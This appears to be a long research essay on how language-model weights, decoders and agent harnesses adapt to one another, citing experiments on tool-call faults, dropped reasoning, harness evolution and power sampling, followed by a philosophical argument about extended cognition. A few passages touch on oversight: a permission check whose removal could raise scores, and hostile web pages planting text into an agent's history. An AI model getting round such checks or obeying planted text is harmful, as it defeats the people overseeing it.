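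Pi's tool takes a file path and a list of edits, each with one field for the old text and one for the new. In the failed calls that Ronacher inspected, both texts were correct to the byte, but the model then added fields that don't exist, such as "requireUnique", "matchCase" and "in_file". Pi rejected these calls and prompted the model to try again.

The fault appeared in long sessions in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem, but never on a fresh request to edit a file. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. If attempts failed independently, two in a row would fail only 4% of the time, so the fault would mostly waste calls and rarely prevent an edit. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and turning on Anthropic's strict mode eliminated the fault in Ronacher's tests. Strict mode presumably works in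 the decoder, which can exclude any token that the tool's definition doesn't allow. If so, a change to the decoder compensated for a fault in the network's scores.

Ronacher suspects the cause is training with a forgiving harness. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepts several names for the same field, repairs some malformed text and silently discards fields it doesn't recognize. If reinforcement learning used a harness like this, a call with an invented field would succeed as often as a correct one. The reward would then not make invented fields less likely, just as it doesn't make "Go" more likely than "NavigateTo" when the harness accepts both.

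That could explain why training did not remove the fault, but not why newer models have it and older ones don't. Ronacher also guesses that the newer models have adapted more closely to Claude Code's edit tool, which allows one optional field besides the old and new text. The network may therefore give a high probability to one more field after it writes the new text. Pi's tool has no such field and so supplies no name for it, which would explain why the invented names vary so much.

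This remains a hypothesis, because Anthropic hasn't published its training environments and Ronacher had no pair of models that differed only in how forgiving their training harness was. The OpenAI Codex models he tested didn't show the fault, so it isn't common to all recent coding models. If the hypothesis is right, developers could discourage the fault by penalizing malformed calls during training, as MiniMax does.

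### Keeping or dropping earlier reasoning

The harness controls both the form of the tools and how much a model can read of its own earlier reasoning. At each step t, the model writes reasoning r_t and a tool call a_t, then receives a result o_t. Some harnesses add all three to the history. Others add only the call and its result, which saves a lot of space because the reasoning is often by far the longest part.

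MiniMax trained its M2 model to work with its earlier reasoning in its context. Soon after the release, the company found that many users' software was discarding that reasoning, partly because a widely used programming interface could not send it back to the model. *Interleaved Thinking Unlocks Reliable MiniMax-M2 Agentic Capability* (MiniMax, 2025) gives the model's scores with and without the earlier reasoning.

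| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench (web research) | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* tells users that the model's "context is its memory" and attributes many of their complaints about performance to lost reasoning.

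We would expect these losses if training had fitted the weights to a history that includes reasoning. But dropping the reasoning also removes information, which could hurt the performance of even a model that had never adapted to a particular harness. If lost information were the whole explanation, other models should lose about as much on the same tasks.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, tested this with eight open models on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. They removed the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept the tool calls, their results, and any reasoning from the current turn.

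| Model | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Most of the models managed about as well without their earlier reasoning, sometimes by repeating work. Qwen3-8B completed one task in 6 calls with its reasoning and in 410 calls without it. Baichuan-M2-32B failed almost every task, and in one example it made a single call and then stopped. The other 32-billion-weight models coped with the same kinds of tasks, so those tasks can't have required the missing information. Li and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each model was trained, but they didn't test this.

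A history that keeps the reasoning for only some turns may cause problems of its own. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from only the first 40% of turns, R1-Distill-14B repeated an identical call in 66.4% of its sessions, compared with 22.7% when they removed it from all earlier turns and 16.8% when they removed none. In one session, the model listed the same directory 418 times.

Other studies found smaller effects, not all in the same direction. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3 models by 2% to 5% on the multi-turn part of the same benchmark, including the 8B model for which Li and colleagues found no benefit. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to think between tool calls, reports that keeping the reasoning helped on all seven of its benchmarks. *Can Large Language Models Extend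 Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested conversations about bargaining, emotional support and similar goals, and found that Qwen3.8-Flash had a lower average score on three of four tests when earlier reasoning was kept.

The strongest apparent counterexample is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which normally retains its reasoning when it uses tools. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted all of this model's earlier reasoning on 80 long tasks, and its average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8. The improvement is probably exaggerated, because deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the score by 5.3 points. Their own method, which deletes selected passages, gained 11.1 points on these 80 tasks but only 1.9 on the full set of 260. Still, deleting the reasoning probably did not seriously harm this model's performance on these tasks.

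In another experiment, Wang and colleagues froze a task partway through and changed only what the model could read. The model scored 0.872 when it could read all of its reasoning and 0.675 when it could read none of it. The most recent reasoning alone restored the full score. In a task where the model had already written the relevant code to disk, deleting the later reasoning made no difference. When the researchers hid an error message that the model had already seen, it ran another command and got the same error.

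Dropping reasoning therefore seems to matter most when it contains information that the model still needs and that isn't recorded elsewhere. This may explain why M2 lost only 2.2 points on software repairs, where the edited files preserve much of the work, but 23 points in customer service, where a plan may exist only in the reasoning. It doesn't explain why Baichuan-M2-32B collapsed on tasks that other models completed from the same record of calls and results.

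## Control code fitted to the weights, and functions that move between them

Reinforcement learning in a fixed harness adapts only the network's weights, and most of the experiments described so far work this way. In the household simulation that Kim and colleagues used, for instance, training changed how the network wrote tool calls but not the tools themselves. Co-adaptation also requires somebody to change the control code to suit the weights.

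Reinforcement learning and harness evolution both try to raise J(θ, H), the average score of a network with weights θ in harness H. Reinforcement learning holds H fixed and changes θ, while harness evolution holds θ fixed and changes H. Because a harness is a program, J has no gradient with respect to H, so harness evolution has to search by trying out edits.

### Keeping the edits that help

Programmers have long adjusted control code to their models by hand. NVIDIA's programmers, for example, timed interruptions to fit their model's text. Automated harness evolution gives much of this work to a language model. After the agent attempts a batch of tasks, the editing model reads records of the failures and proposes a change to the prompts, tools or control flow. A program then runs the edited harness and keeps the change if the score improves.

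Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, ran this loop on a travel-planning test. After 13 rounds, a Qwen model with four billion weights scored 0.30, up from 0.16, on tasks the loop had never used. The score rose mostly because the model delivered a plan in 90% of attempts instead of 55%. The most valuable edits added tools and a file of lessons from past failures, while most of the added checks and blocks made little difference.

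An edit can also look useful by luck. If a search measures K harnesses with random error of standard deviation s and keeps the best, the winner's score overstates its true value, on average, by up to about

s √(2 ln K)

With Tian and colleagues' error of 0.023 per run and 26 candidates, that is 0.059, or nearly half the gain above. Averaging four runs per candidate halves the 0.059. Tian and colleagues also measured each accepted harness again before comparing anything else with it.

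Edits can also interfere with one another. *HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) describes an editing system that rejects any change that makes a previously solved task fail. In one customer-service test, the system still added a reminder to the agent's instructions round after round. Success reached 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict, and a sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7%. The system recovered after it replaced the reminders with a different structure.

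### A harness evolved for Qwen

A harness evolved around one set of weights may not suit the model after those weights change. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, tested this at Salesforce on seven business tasks, including payroll auditing, stock alerts, browser automation and code refactoring. The agent was Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion weights, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed edits to the harness. Many of the edits filled obvious gaps by spelling out the payroll rules, adding a tool that listed the whole product catalog, and giving the website agent a way to submit its answer.

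Gemini did even better than Qwen in the finished harness, so Yu and colleagues tried to teach Qwen to imitate it. They used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train Qwen on the text of Gemini's successful attempts, mixed with some of Qwen's own. The table gives average success on held-out tasks.

| Agent | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original weights | 29.2% | 78.0% |
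| Qwen, after imitating Gemini | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen, after corrections to failed turns | not reported | 79.7% |
| Gemini, original weights | 84.4% | 93.6% |

Imitation helped Qwen in the original harness but hurt it in the evolved one, where success fell on all seven tasks, by 4.2 to 29.9 points. Google's open model Gemma showed the same pattern on the website task. Its success rose from 46.7% to 55.6% with an evolved harness and fell to 41.1% after imitation.

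Yu and colleagues conclude that training Qwen to imitate Gemini broke the fit between model and harness. They say the harness had evolved around Qwen's own way of planning, and imitation replaced this with Gemini's way, which Qwen couldn't carry out. In one payroll audit, the evolved harness's instructions were to compute the result, check it once and finish. The original Qwen did this in 14 to 20 steps. The retrained Qwen wrote the right output but viewed it 29 times and still hadn't finished after 78 steps. Planning errors rose from 1.1% of failures to 14.6%.

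Those percentages are shares of failures, though, and the number of failures also changed. Multiplying each share by the failure rate gives a rough count per 100 attempts.

| Harness | Planning failures before and after imitation | Missing-knowledge failures before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 → 7.4 | 43.2 → 35.1 |
| Evolved | 0.2 → 5.4 | 10.2 → 16.4 |

The counts are approximate because the shares pool attempts from all the tasks, while the success rates weight every task equally. Even so, imitation seems to have damaged planning about as much in the original harness as in the evolved one. The larger difference is in missing knowledge, which imitation reduced in one harness and increased in the other. A simpler explanation than broken planning may therefore be that the evolved harness already supplied most of what Gemini's examples could teach, so imitation could add little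 there but still do considerable harm.

The correction method changed much less of Qwen's behavior. An automated agent found the turn at which each of Qwen's own failed attempts went wrong, and an expert model rewrote only that turn. Training on these corrections gave 79.7%, a gain of 1.7 points. That gain is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so the evidence that correction improves the agent is weaker than the evidence that it avoids the harm of imitation.

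Gemini's scores are evidence against the idea that the harness fits only Qwen. Gemini was never the agent while the harness evolved, yet its success rate rose from 84.4% to 93.6%. The new harness eliminated 69% of Qwen's failures and 59% of Gemini's. Most of Gemini's gain came from three tasks, especially stock alerts, where success rose from 51.7% to 94.4%, probably partly because of the new catalog tool, whose absence would hinder any model. However, Gemini wrote the edits, so it may have found this harness easier to use than another strong model would.

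### Changing both in one loop

*HarnessX* changes both the harness and the weights in the same loop. In each round, the current agent attempts every task and a fixed checker scores the attempts. The records, labeled with the harness version that produced them, go into a buffer. An editing model reads the buffer and proposes a change to the harness. GRPO uses the same buffer to update the weights, without further attempts at the tasks. The next round starts with the new harness and the new weights.

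The buffer holds the last four rounds, so a GRPO group can contain attempts at one task from several harnesses, whose tools may have different names and formats. The trainer therefore computes each token's probability given the prompt and tool descriptions used in that attempt.

Training across harnesses could make the weights less dependent on any one of them. Suppose half of the attempts use a harness that accepts only "Go", half use one that accepts only "NavigateTo", and the prompt always describes the tool in use. A fixed preference for "Go" would fail half the time, while copying the name from the description would always work, so training would reward the network for reading the description. The HarnessX team didn't test the trained weights in a harness from outside the run, so it is unknown whether this happened. The harnesses in the buffer were also successive edits of one another,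 so they varied far less than the hundreds of harnesses in MiniMax's training.

The team also expects the network to learn from contrasts between harnesses, but this is less likely to work. If every attempt in the new harness succeeds and every attempt in the old one fails, the successes get positive advantages and the failures get negative ones. But the network didn't choose its harness, and every attempt within a harness has the same advantage, so the advantage's contribution to the gradient averages to zero over the decoder's draws. The useful signal still has to come from attempts that differ within one harness.

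With a Qwen model of nine billion weights, the joint loop's best score on GAIA, the general-assistant test, was 41.7%, compared with 37.4% when only the harness changed. On WebShop, a shopping test, the best scores were 54.0% and 49.0%, respectively. The average advantage of 4.7 points is hard to interpret because the team measured it on the same tasks it used to edit the harness and train the weights. The team also reports no run that trained the weights in a fixed harness, so some of the gain may come from weight training alone.

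Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*. Their agent, a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, answered customers under a company's written policy. The same model diagnosed failed conversations and wrote new rules, and the researchers then used GRPO to train the agent's weights with those rules in its context. After two rounds, they tested every combination of rules and weights on tasks that the loop had not used.

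| Rules | Weights | Retail success | Airline success |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 72.6% | 56.0% |
| evolved | original | 77.4% | 68.5% |
| original | trained | 78.3% | 62.5% |
| evolved | trained | 85.1% | 75.5% |

The two parts co-adapted, each changing in response to the other, and the combination did best. But each part also improved the system when paired with the other's original version, so two parts can evidently adapt to each other without either becoming useless alone. In the airline tests, the separate gains of 12.5 and 6.5 points add up to 19, close to the joint gain of 19.5.

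Some work called co-evolution isn't co-adaptation in this sense. In *Evo²*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the model that edits the harness but keep the weights of the model that works inside it fixed. The editor gets better at writing harnesses, and the harnesses come to suit the working model, but the working model doesn't adapt to them.

### Brain-body mismatch

When the weights and the harness both keep changing, they can stop working well together. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, call this brain-body mismatch. It occurs when a harness requires behavior that the weights haven't learned, or prevents the network from using abilities it has. For example, a network may still write its tool calls in XML after the harness has switched to JSON, so the harness rejects calls that are otherwise correct. The name implies that the model,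 as the "brain", does the reasoning, but the problem would be the same if the reasoning belonged to both the model and the harness.

Su and colleagues measure the visible part of the mismatch with a turn-level rate:

TIMR = Σ_τ Σ_u v(τ, u) / Σ_τ n(τ)

Here n(τ) is the number of turns the model took in attempt τ, and v(τ, u) is 1 if turn u called a tool that doesn't exist, broke a tool's rules or was malformed, and 0 otherwise. If ten attempts of 20 turns have three such turns in total, the rate is 1.5%. A bad turn counts even if the agent recovers from it, so the rate would include the invented fields that Ronacher saw in Claude's edits.

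In the main test, the agent reads the record of a failed team of AI agents and identifies which agent made the decisive error and at which step. When only the harness changed, the mismatch rate was above 1% in eight of ten rounds. When both the harness and the weights changed, it never exceeded 0.22%. When only the weights changed, the network operated its harness with almost no mismatches, but the agent found the right step at most 35% of the time, compared with about 45% for the full method.

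Su and colleagues also kept every earlier version of the weights and the harness, so that they could pair a new harness with old weights. In a run on database queries, they measured the mismatch for every combination. The weights from round 3 fitted the harnesses of rounds 4 to 9 poorly, but they had the lowest mismatch of any weights with the harness of round 10, even though they had never trained in it. That pair got the best score of the run. The measurements are on a rescaled axis, so the size of the differences is unclear, but they suggest that weights and a harness can fit closely without having trained together.

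### Harness behavior that moves into the weights

Besides fitting the weights and the harness to each other, training can transfer a job from one to the other. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) starts with a procedure written as a flowchart. Ordinarily, a harness would track the agent's place in the flowchart and insert a new prompt at every turn. Here the harness only generates example conversations that follow each path through the chart. After training on these conversations, the model follows the procedure without a harness.

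*Training with Harnesses* (2026) uses a model as its own teacher. The student answers a problem directly, while the teacher has the results of a harness that looks things up, makes intermediate calls to the model and checks the work. Training moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's, and the student runs without the harness at test time. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), another model applies the lessons of an evolved harness by rewriting the student's proposed actions before they run. Training on the rewritten attempts raised the student's success rate in the plain harness from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly more than the 41.7% the untrained student achieved with the evolved harness.

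Tian and colleagues tested how much of their travel-planning gain would transfer from the harness to the weights. They trained a small set of added weights on the model's best attempts in the evolved harness, then scored each combination of weights and harness on held-out tasks.

| Model | Weights | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | original | 0.164 | 0.297 |
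| 4 billion weights | trained | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| 9 billion weights | original | 0.323 | 0.442 |
| 9 billion weights | trained | 0.454 | 0.449 |

For both models, training the weights improved performance about as much as evolving the harness. The smaller model gained more from having both, but once the larger model was trained, the evolved harness gave it no further benefit. When Tian and colleagues trained the larger model on the same text with the answers shuffled among the examples, it did far worse than the untrained model, so the gain came from what the examples contained.

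The transfer failed on a web-browsing test, where the most helpful edit kept the last two pages in the model's context instead of one. The evolved harness raised success on held-out tasks from 25.6% to 34.4%, but weights trained on its successful attempts scored only 21.6% and 23.1% in the original harness, no better than the untrained weights after allowing for noise. Tian and colleagues conclude that training can absorb edits that change what the model writes, but not edits that change its input. Two tests are weak evidence for a general rule, but the reason behind it is sound. A network may learn when to consult an earlier page, but training can't store the contents of pages that haven't been opened yet.

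Facts that never change could go into the weights, but training doesn't necessarily put them there. In the airline tests, Zhang and colleagues' evolved rules included the formula for free baggage. The model had this formula in its context during training, so the reward never depended on remembering it. When they restored the original rules, the trained model failed all 28 baggage conversations in which it didn't open the document with the allowance. Weights can come to depend on control code because the code does a job they would otherwise have had to learn. The same dependence arises when top-p truncation removes a fatal token during training and the network never learns to avoid it.

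Where the transfer works, the line between network and harness seems a poor guide to what counts as reasoning. Suppose a harness makes an agent list the constraints before it plans a trip, and training then teaches the network to do so unprompted. It would be odd to say that listing the constraints became part of the reasoning only after that training. But some of a harness's functions can't move into the network. Running a program or fetching a new page requires something outside it. Nor can weights replace the kind of control de Macedo requires, which works whether or not the model complies. Even if training makes a forbidden action very unlikely, the model could still take it unless the harness blocks it.

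### Networks that set their own temperature

Parts of the decoder can move into the network too. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024), a small added module chooses among several preset temperatures for the next token. Its input is h, the list of numbers from which the network computes its logits. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) adds modules that predict both temperature and top-p. Ordinary top-p is difficult to train because a slight change in the threshold usually has no effect and occasionally removes a whole token, which leaves no useful gradient. During training, the method therefore lowers the probabilities of tokens beyond the threshold gradually instead of cutting them off.

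Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, train such a module by reinforcement learning together with the rest of the network. At each token, the module first draws whether to change the temperature at all. If so, it draws a number z between 0 and 1 and sets

T = 0.6 + 0.9z

so z = 0.5 gives a temperature of 1.05. The decoder then samples the token as usual. After a group of attempts, GRPO updates the network with the recorded temperatures held fixed, then updates the module with the recorded tokens held fixed. Both updates use the same reward. If a high temperature at some point led to a right answer, training makes both that temperature and the token that followed it more likely.

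The simplest form of co-adaptation is between the weights that score tokens and the rule for sampling them. Zhou and colleagues used rewards to train a module that sets the sampling temperature along with the network. With a Qwen model of four billion weights, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 40.9%, compared with 39.6% for the best of three fixed temperatures. The module tended to choose high temperatures at words such as "assume" and "consider" and low ones during calculation. Zhou and colleagues tested each trained network only with its own way of setting the temperature, so their results don't show how much the token scores depend on the module. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) also learns the temperature from rewards during training, but it uses a separate outer loop that favors whichever temperatures make successful attempts more likely.

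By Sutton and Barto's rule of thumb, a fixed temperature is outside the agent, but one that the network can change freely seems to be inside. Yet in both cases the decoder divides the logits by the temperature and draws a token at random, and a developer could build either temperature into the network without changing the probability of any text. Letting the network set the temperature therefore doesn't make the line between reasoner and decoder any more principled. The more important change is that the temperature now depends on the state of the problem instead of being the same at every token.

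### Sampling in place of training

A sampler can also take over some of the work that training would otherwise do. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), a base model, meaning one that has had no reinforcement learning, matched a model trained with it on single-attempt reasoning tests, and sometimes did better. The method involves no training and no checker. It samples whole texts y from a power distribution,

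p_α(y) ∝ p(y)^α

where p(y) is the probability the base model gives to the complete text. An α above 1 favors texts that the model already finds probable.

Sampling from the power distribution resembles lowering the temperature, but it can favor a different first step. Suppose the first step of an answer is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete text has probability 0.2. After B there is only one continuation, so that text has probability 0.4. With α = 4, the power distribution gives B a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and A a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048, so it produces B 84% of the time. Sampling each token at the corresponding temperature of 0.25 gives B a weight of 0.4⁴ and A a weight of 0.6⁴, so it produces A 84% of the time. The results differ because the power distribution weights a step by the probabilities of the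 complete texts that follow from it, while low-temperature sampling uses only the probability of the step itself.

Adding up the probabilities of all possible texts would take far too long, so the sampler uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. It writes a passage, repeatedly proposes a rewrite of part of it, and accepts or rejects each one according to the probabilities. The network therefore generates many tokens that never appear in the answer.

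Later tests showed narrower benefits. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, power sampling with α = 4 improved three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points on 500 mathematics problems. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling did not recover the gain from reinforcement learning for either Qwen model tested. With the eight-billion-weight model, it scored 20.4% on the 2025 problems, compared with 23.3% for greedy decoding. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) built a sampler that follows the power distribution more closely, but it beat low-temperature decoding only when the base model was already fairly well suited to the task.

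The power distribution is nevertheless one that training can produce as well. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows this with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a text by its own log-probability under the base model. Training looks for the distribution q that maximizes

E_q[log p(y)] − β KL(q ‖ p)

where the last term is a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Setting the derivative to zero gives

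q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

which is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. A β of one third gives α = 4. The paper uses this result to train a model on its own power samples, so that ordinary decoding can afterwards approximate them cheaply.

A compute-heavy sampler with the original weights and a simple sampler with new weights could thus produce the same answers equally often. The line between decoder and network would then mainly determine whether the computation happens during every answer or once in advance. It would be strange if that alone decided whether the sampler's work counted as reasoning. But the equivalence holds only when the reward comes from the model's own probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and a checker's verdicts can contain information that no sampler could extract from the base model. That may be why power sampling fell short on the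 AIME problems.

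## Mutual adaptation as a reason to count two parts as one system

If the present line between network and harness is a poor guide to what does the reasoning, the history of the parts may be a better one. Over many rounds of training and editing, a network and its control code can come to suit each other, and it is tempting to conclude that they have become one thing. This is the integration argument. Written out, it has four premises:

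1. Training shaped these weights to work with this control code.
2. Developers, or programs they ran, shaped this control code to work with these weights.
3. Parts that have changed to suit each other, and that reliably operate together, form one functional whole.
4. When such a whole reasons, the reasoning belongs to the whole and not to one of its parts.

It follows that the network and the control code do the reasoning together. This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Its first two premises come from machine learning, and the third is adapted from philosophical work on notebooks and kitchen knives.

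The first two premises are factual claims that are true of some systems and not others. The first is true of most reasoning models to some degree. The second is true only if someone works on the code with a particular model in mind, as happened with the airline agent whose rules and weights changed alternately.

Someone who accepts the first three premises could still dispute the fourth. Engineers design a car's gearbox to suit its engine, and the two form one drivetrain, but only the engine burns fuel. Similarly, one could hold that only the network reasons and that the control code just passes on the results.

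### From Otto's notebook to Sterelny's scale

The third premise comes from the extended mind thesis, which holds that a person's thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the body. Clark and Chalmers argued for it in *The extended mind* (1998) with the example of Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes useful addresses in a notebook and looks them up as automatically as other people remember them. They reasoned that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head. This test concerns what the notebook does now. They also considered requiring that Otto had endorsed the information in the past, but Heersmink notes in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (2014) that they doubted this was necessary.

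The philosopher Kim Sterelny prefers to call minds scaffolded rather than extended. Colombetti and Krueger, in *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, trace this preference to the theory of niche construction, which describes how organisms change their surroundings and then adapt to the changes. A beaver's dam, for example, alters how the beaver and its offspring live. People do something similar with calendars, mathematical notation and computers. Sterelny treats extended minds as a special case of this process. In the standard examples, one person relies on a highly trusted resource that fits them closely. Many other resources support thinking without fitting as closely, and Sterelny holds that any line between a part of the mind and a mere resource "must be arbitrary".

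The third premise comes from one of Sterelny's three measures of the relation between user and resource. As Heersmink presents it, this measure runs from interchangeable through individualized to entrenched. Most of the books in Sterelny's professional library are interchangeable, because another copy would do as well. A few are individualized, with underlining and comments that are more useful to him than to anyone else. A resource is entrenched when its user has also adapted to it. Sterelny doesn't think he has adapted to any of his books, but he allows that a Locke scholar's working habits might come to fit a heavily annotated set of Locke as closely as the annotations fit the scholar. Otto's notebook is a clearer case, since he chose its contents and has built his routines around it.

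Heersmink treats the change in the user as a separate measure of integration, which he calls transformation. Children who learn arithmetic on paper can later do some of it in their heads, and a person who has used a city map for long enough stops needing it. His other measures include how information flows between user and resource, how reliably the resource is available and how long the relationship lasts. A user and resource that score high on all the measures are tightly integrated.

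Neither philosopher offers the third premise, though. Heersmink states that his measures are not necessary and sufficient conditions for anything. He also explains why the principle behind them, that tools complement brains by doing what brains do badly, is not an if-then rule. Countless things outside the head complement what happens inside it, and a rule that counted them all as part of the mind would make the mind absurdly large. The third premise is an if-then rule of this kind: if two things reach the far end of Sterelny's scale, they become one system.

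Colombetti and Krueger like the scale partly because it lets them avoid the question of when the surroundings become part of the mind. They think that dispute is deadlocked, with each side proposing criteria that appeal only to people who already share its intuitions. Avoiding the question works well for studying how people use music or handbags to manage their moods, but somebody who wants to know what does the reasoning needs a boundary, or at least a reason to do without one.

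### Water and cooking pots

A fish's fins are closely adapted to water, and the fish would be helpless out of it, but the water is not part of the fish. This example would be a problem for an argument that relied on the first premise alone, but it doesn't count against the third, because the water has not adapted to the fish. Even a fish that pushes off from swirls made by its own tail leaves the sea almost unchanged. A network trained with plain softmax sampling is like the fish, because its weights have adapted to a sampler that nobody altered to suit them.

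Cooking is a harder case. Sterelny (2023), drawing on Richard Wrangham's work, writes that "the whole hominin machinery of ingestion-digestion has been transformed by cooking". People have also designed pots and ovens, and bred animals and crops, to provide food the human gut can handle. Guts and pots have therefore changed to suit each other, and people use them together every day. By the third premise they should form one whole, but people don't consider a saucepan part of the digestive system.

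A defender of the premise could answer that this adaptation holds between humanity and cookware in general, and that the premise should apply only to a particular user and a particular resource. My neighbor's pot would serve me as well as my own, so a pot is interchangeable on Sterelny's scale. The restricted premise excludes the pot, but it still covers a leather boot, which isn't part of its owner's foot. The boot stretches to fit the foot, and the foot hardens where the boot rubs, until nobody else can wear the boot comfortably.

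A better answer is that the integration argument concerns a process rather than a body. It claims that reasoning takes place in both the network and the harness, without claiming that the harness is part of the network. This makes cooking a weaker counterexample. Heat breaks down some starch and protein before they reach the gut, leaving less for the gut to do, so it is not absurd to say that digestion begins with cooking.

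But this answer is inconsistent with the premise that mutual adaptation is a reason to count two parts as one system. A new saucepan softens a potato as well as an old one. The kitchen is a plausible part of digestion because of what its heat does to food, and the long history of mutual adaptation adds nothing to that. Similarly, if a harness's test run is part of an agent's reasoning because the agent reads the errors and changes its plan, it is equally part of the reasoning when the agent's network has never been run in that harness before.

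### Cuckoos, figs and permission checks

Parasites and their hosts also adapt to each other, often very closely, but a cuckoo and its host are still two agents with opposed interests. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts' defenses have led some cuckoos to produce eggs that closely resemble the host's. *The Extended Cuckoo* (Spurrett) describes how well the chicks exploit their foster parents. In England, reed warblers bring more food when they hear recordings of a cuckoo chick's begging, whatever is in the nest. In Spain, where cuckoo chicks have orange mouths, rufous bush chats bring more food to their own chicks if researchers dye the chicks' mouths orange. The same dye has no effect on English reed warblers. The cuckoo's signals can fit the host's nervous system better than those of the host's own young.

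The obvious way to repair the premise is to require that the two parts change toward a common goal. This excludes the cuckoo and the reed warbler, because warblers that learn to reject strange eggs are adapting against the cuckoo. It still covers most of the machine-learning cases, because reinforcement learning and harness evolution are usually both meant to raise the same average score.

Under the repair, figs and the wasps that pollinate them also count as one system. The wasps breed inside the figs and carry pollen between them, and neither species can reproduce without the other, but they are still separate organisms. The repair does establish that some processes are joint, because the fig and the wasp carry out pollination together. The wasp's flight and the fig's ripening are not joint in this sense. Two parts can therefore serve a common end and depend on each other completely, while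 it remains open whether a particular process, such as reasoning, takes place in one of them or in both.

The repair also divides harnesses awkwardly. Many contain a permission check, meant to restrain the network by blocking dangerous commands, and removing it might well raise the score. If only code that serves a common goal belongs to the system, then the parser that reads the agent's commands belongs but the check that runs just after it doesn't, although both affect what the agent does next. That may be the right result, but it isn't what people mean when they say that a model and its harness form one system.

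Spurrett also uses parasites to argue that every external aid to thinking can be turned against its user. He imagines reed warblers that count their feeding trips by leaving markers in the nest and stop after three. A cuckoo chick could then get more food by pushing a marker out. A network is even more exposed to its harness, because the harness controls everything the network reads. Search-R1's harness added first-person sentences to the history to help the model, but a hostile web page can plant text there too. Because exploitation works best where the fit is closest, a close fit is weak evidence of partnership. The history could still be part of the reasoning, since drugs can interfere with a brain too.

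### Greenwood's answer

The philosopher Jennifer Greenwood accepts much of Sterelny's picture but thinks he gives too much attention to physical tools, which people inherit from earlier generations and which influence them in one direction. In her view, the most important resources are those that help to build a brain. A caregiver and an infant respond to each other one to one, from moment to moment, and the infant's emotional capacities develop out of this exchange. According to *Human Development and the Extended Mind* (2017), a review of her book on the subject, she takes the relationship between mothers and infants as support for the view that minds extend beyond the skull.

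The comparison with a caregiver and infant is probably the most helpful one for the integration argument. The decoder and the harness are present while the weights take their final form, much as a caregiver is present while a child's brain develops. A saucepan, by contrast, supplies cooked food to a gut that already works. The caregiver comparison also gives a reason to care about two-way adaptation, because a caregiver who never responded to the infant would not have the same effect.

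The comparison is limited, however, because a child who once needed a parent's help to calm down learns to do it alone. The parent is then no longer part of the process, however much their earlier help mattered. At best, the comparison supports the claim that the network and the control code formed one system during training. Whether that history determines anything about the finished weights is a separate question.

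Greenwood's other reply to Sterelny works against the third premise. She argues that a person using an unfamiliar tool can be a case of extended mind, even though the tool is neither individualized nor entrenched. If she is right, extension doesn't require two parts to have adapted to each other. A defender of a wide view of reasoning in language models could follow her and drop the appeal to mutual adaptation.

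### Coupling and constitution

The best-known objection to the extended mind applies directly to the third premise. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that a causal connection between two things, however close and reliable, doesn't make one part of the other. They call the mistaken inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. Coupling a pencil to a mathematician doesn't make the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4. Similarly, the neurons that lead to a muscle are coupled to it but aren't part of it, and the chemical signal that triggers a contraction isn't part of the contraction.

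It is not obvious that mutual adaptation makes two parts one system. Nerves and muscles develop together, depend on each other and work together for a lifetime, so they are as well adapted to each other as any program is to a network. If that doesn't make the nerve part of the muscle, it is hard to see why a few weeks of training should make the decoder part of the reasoner.

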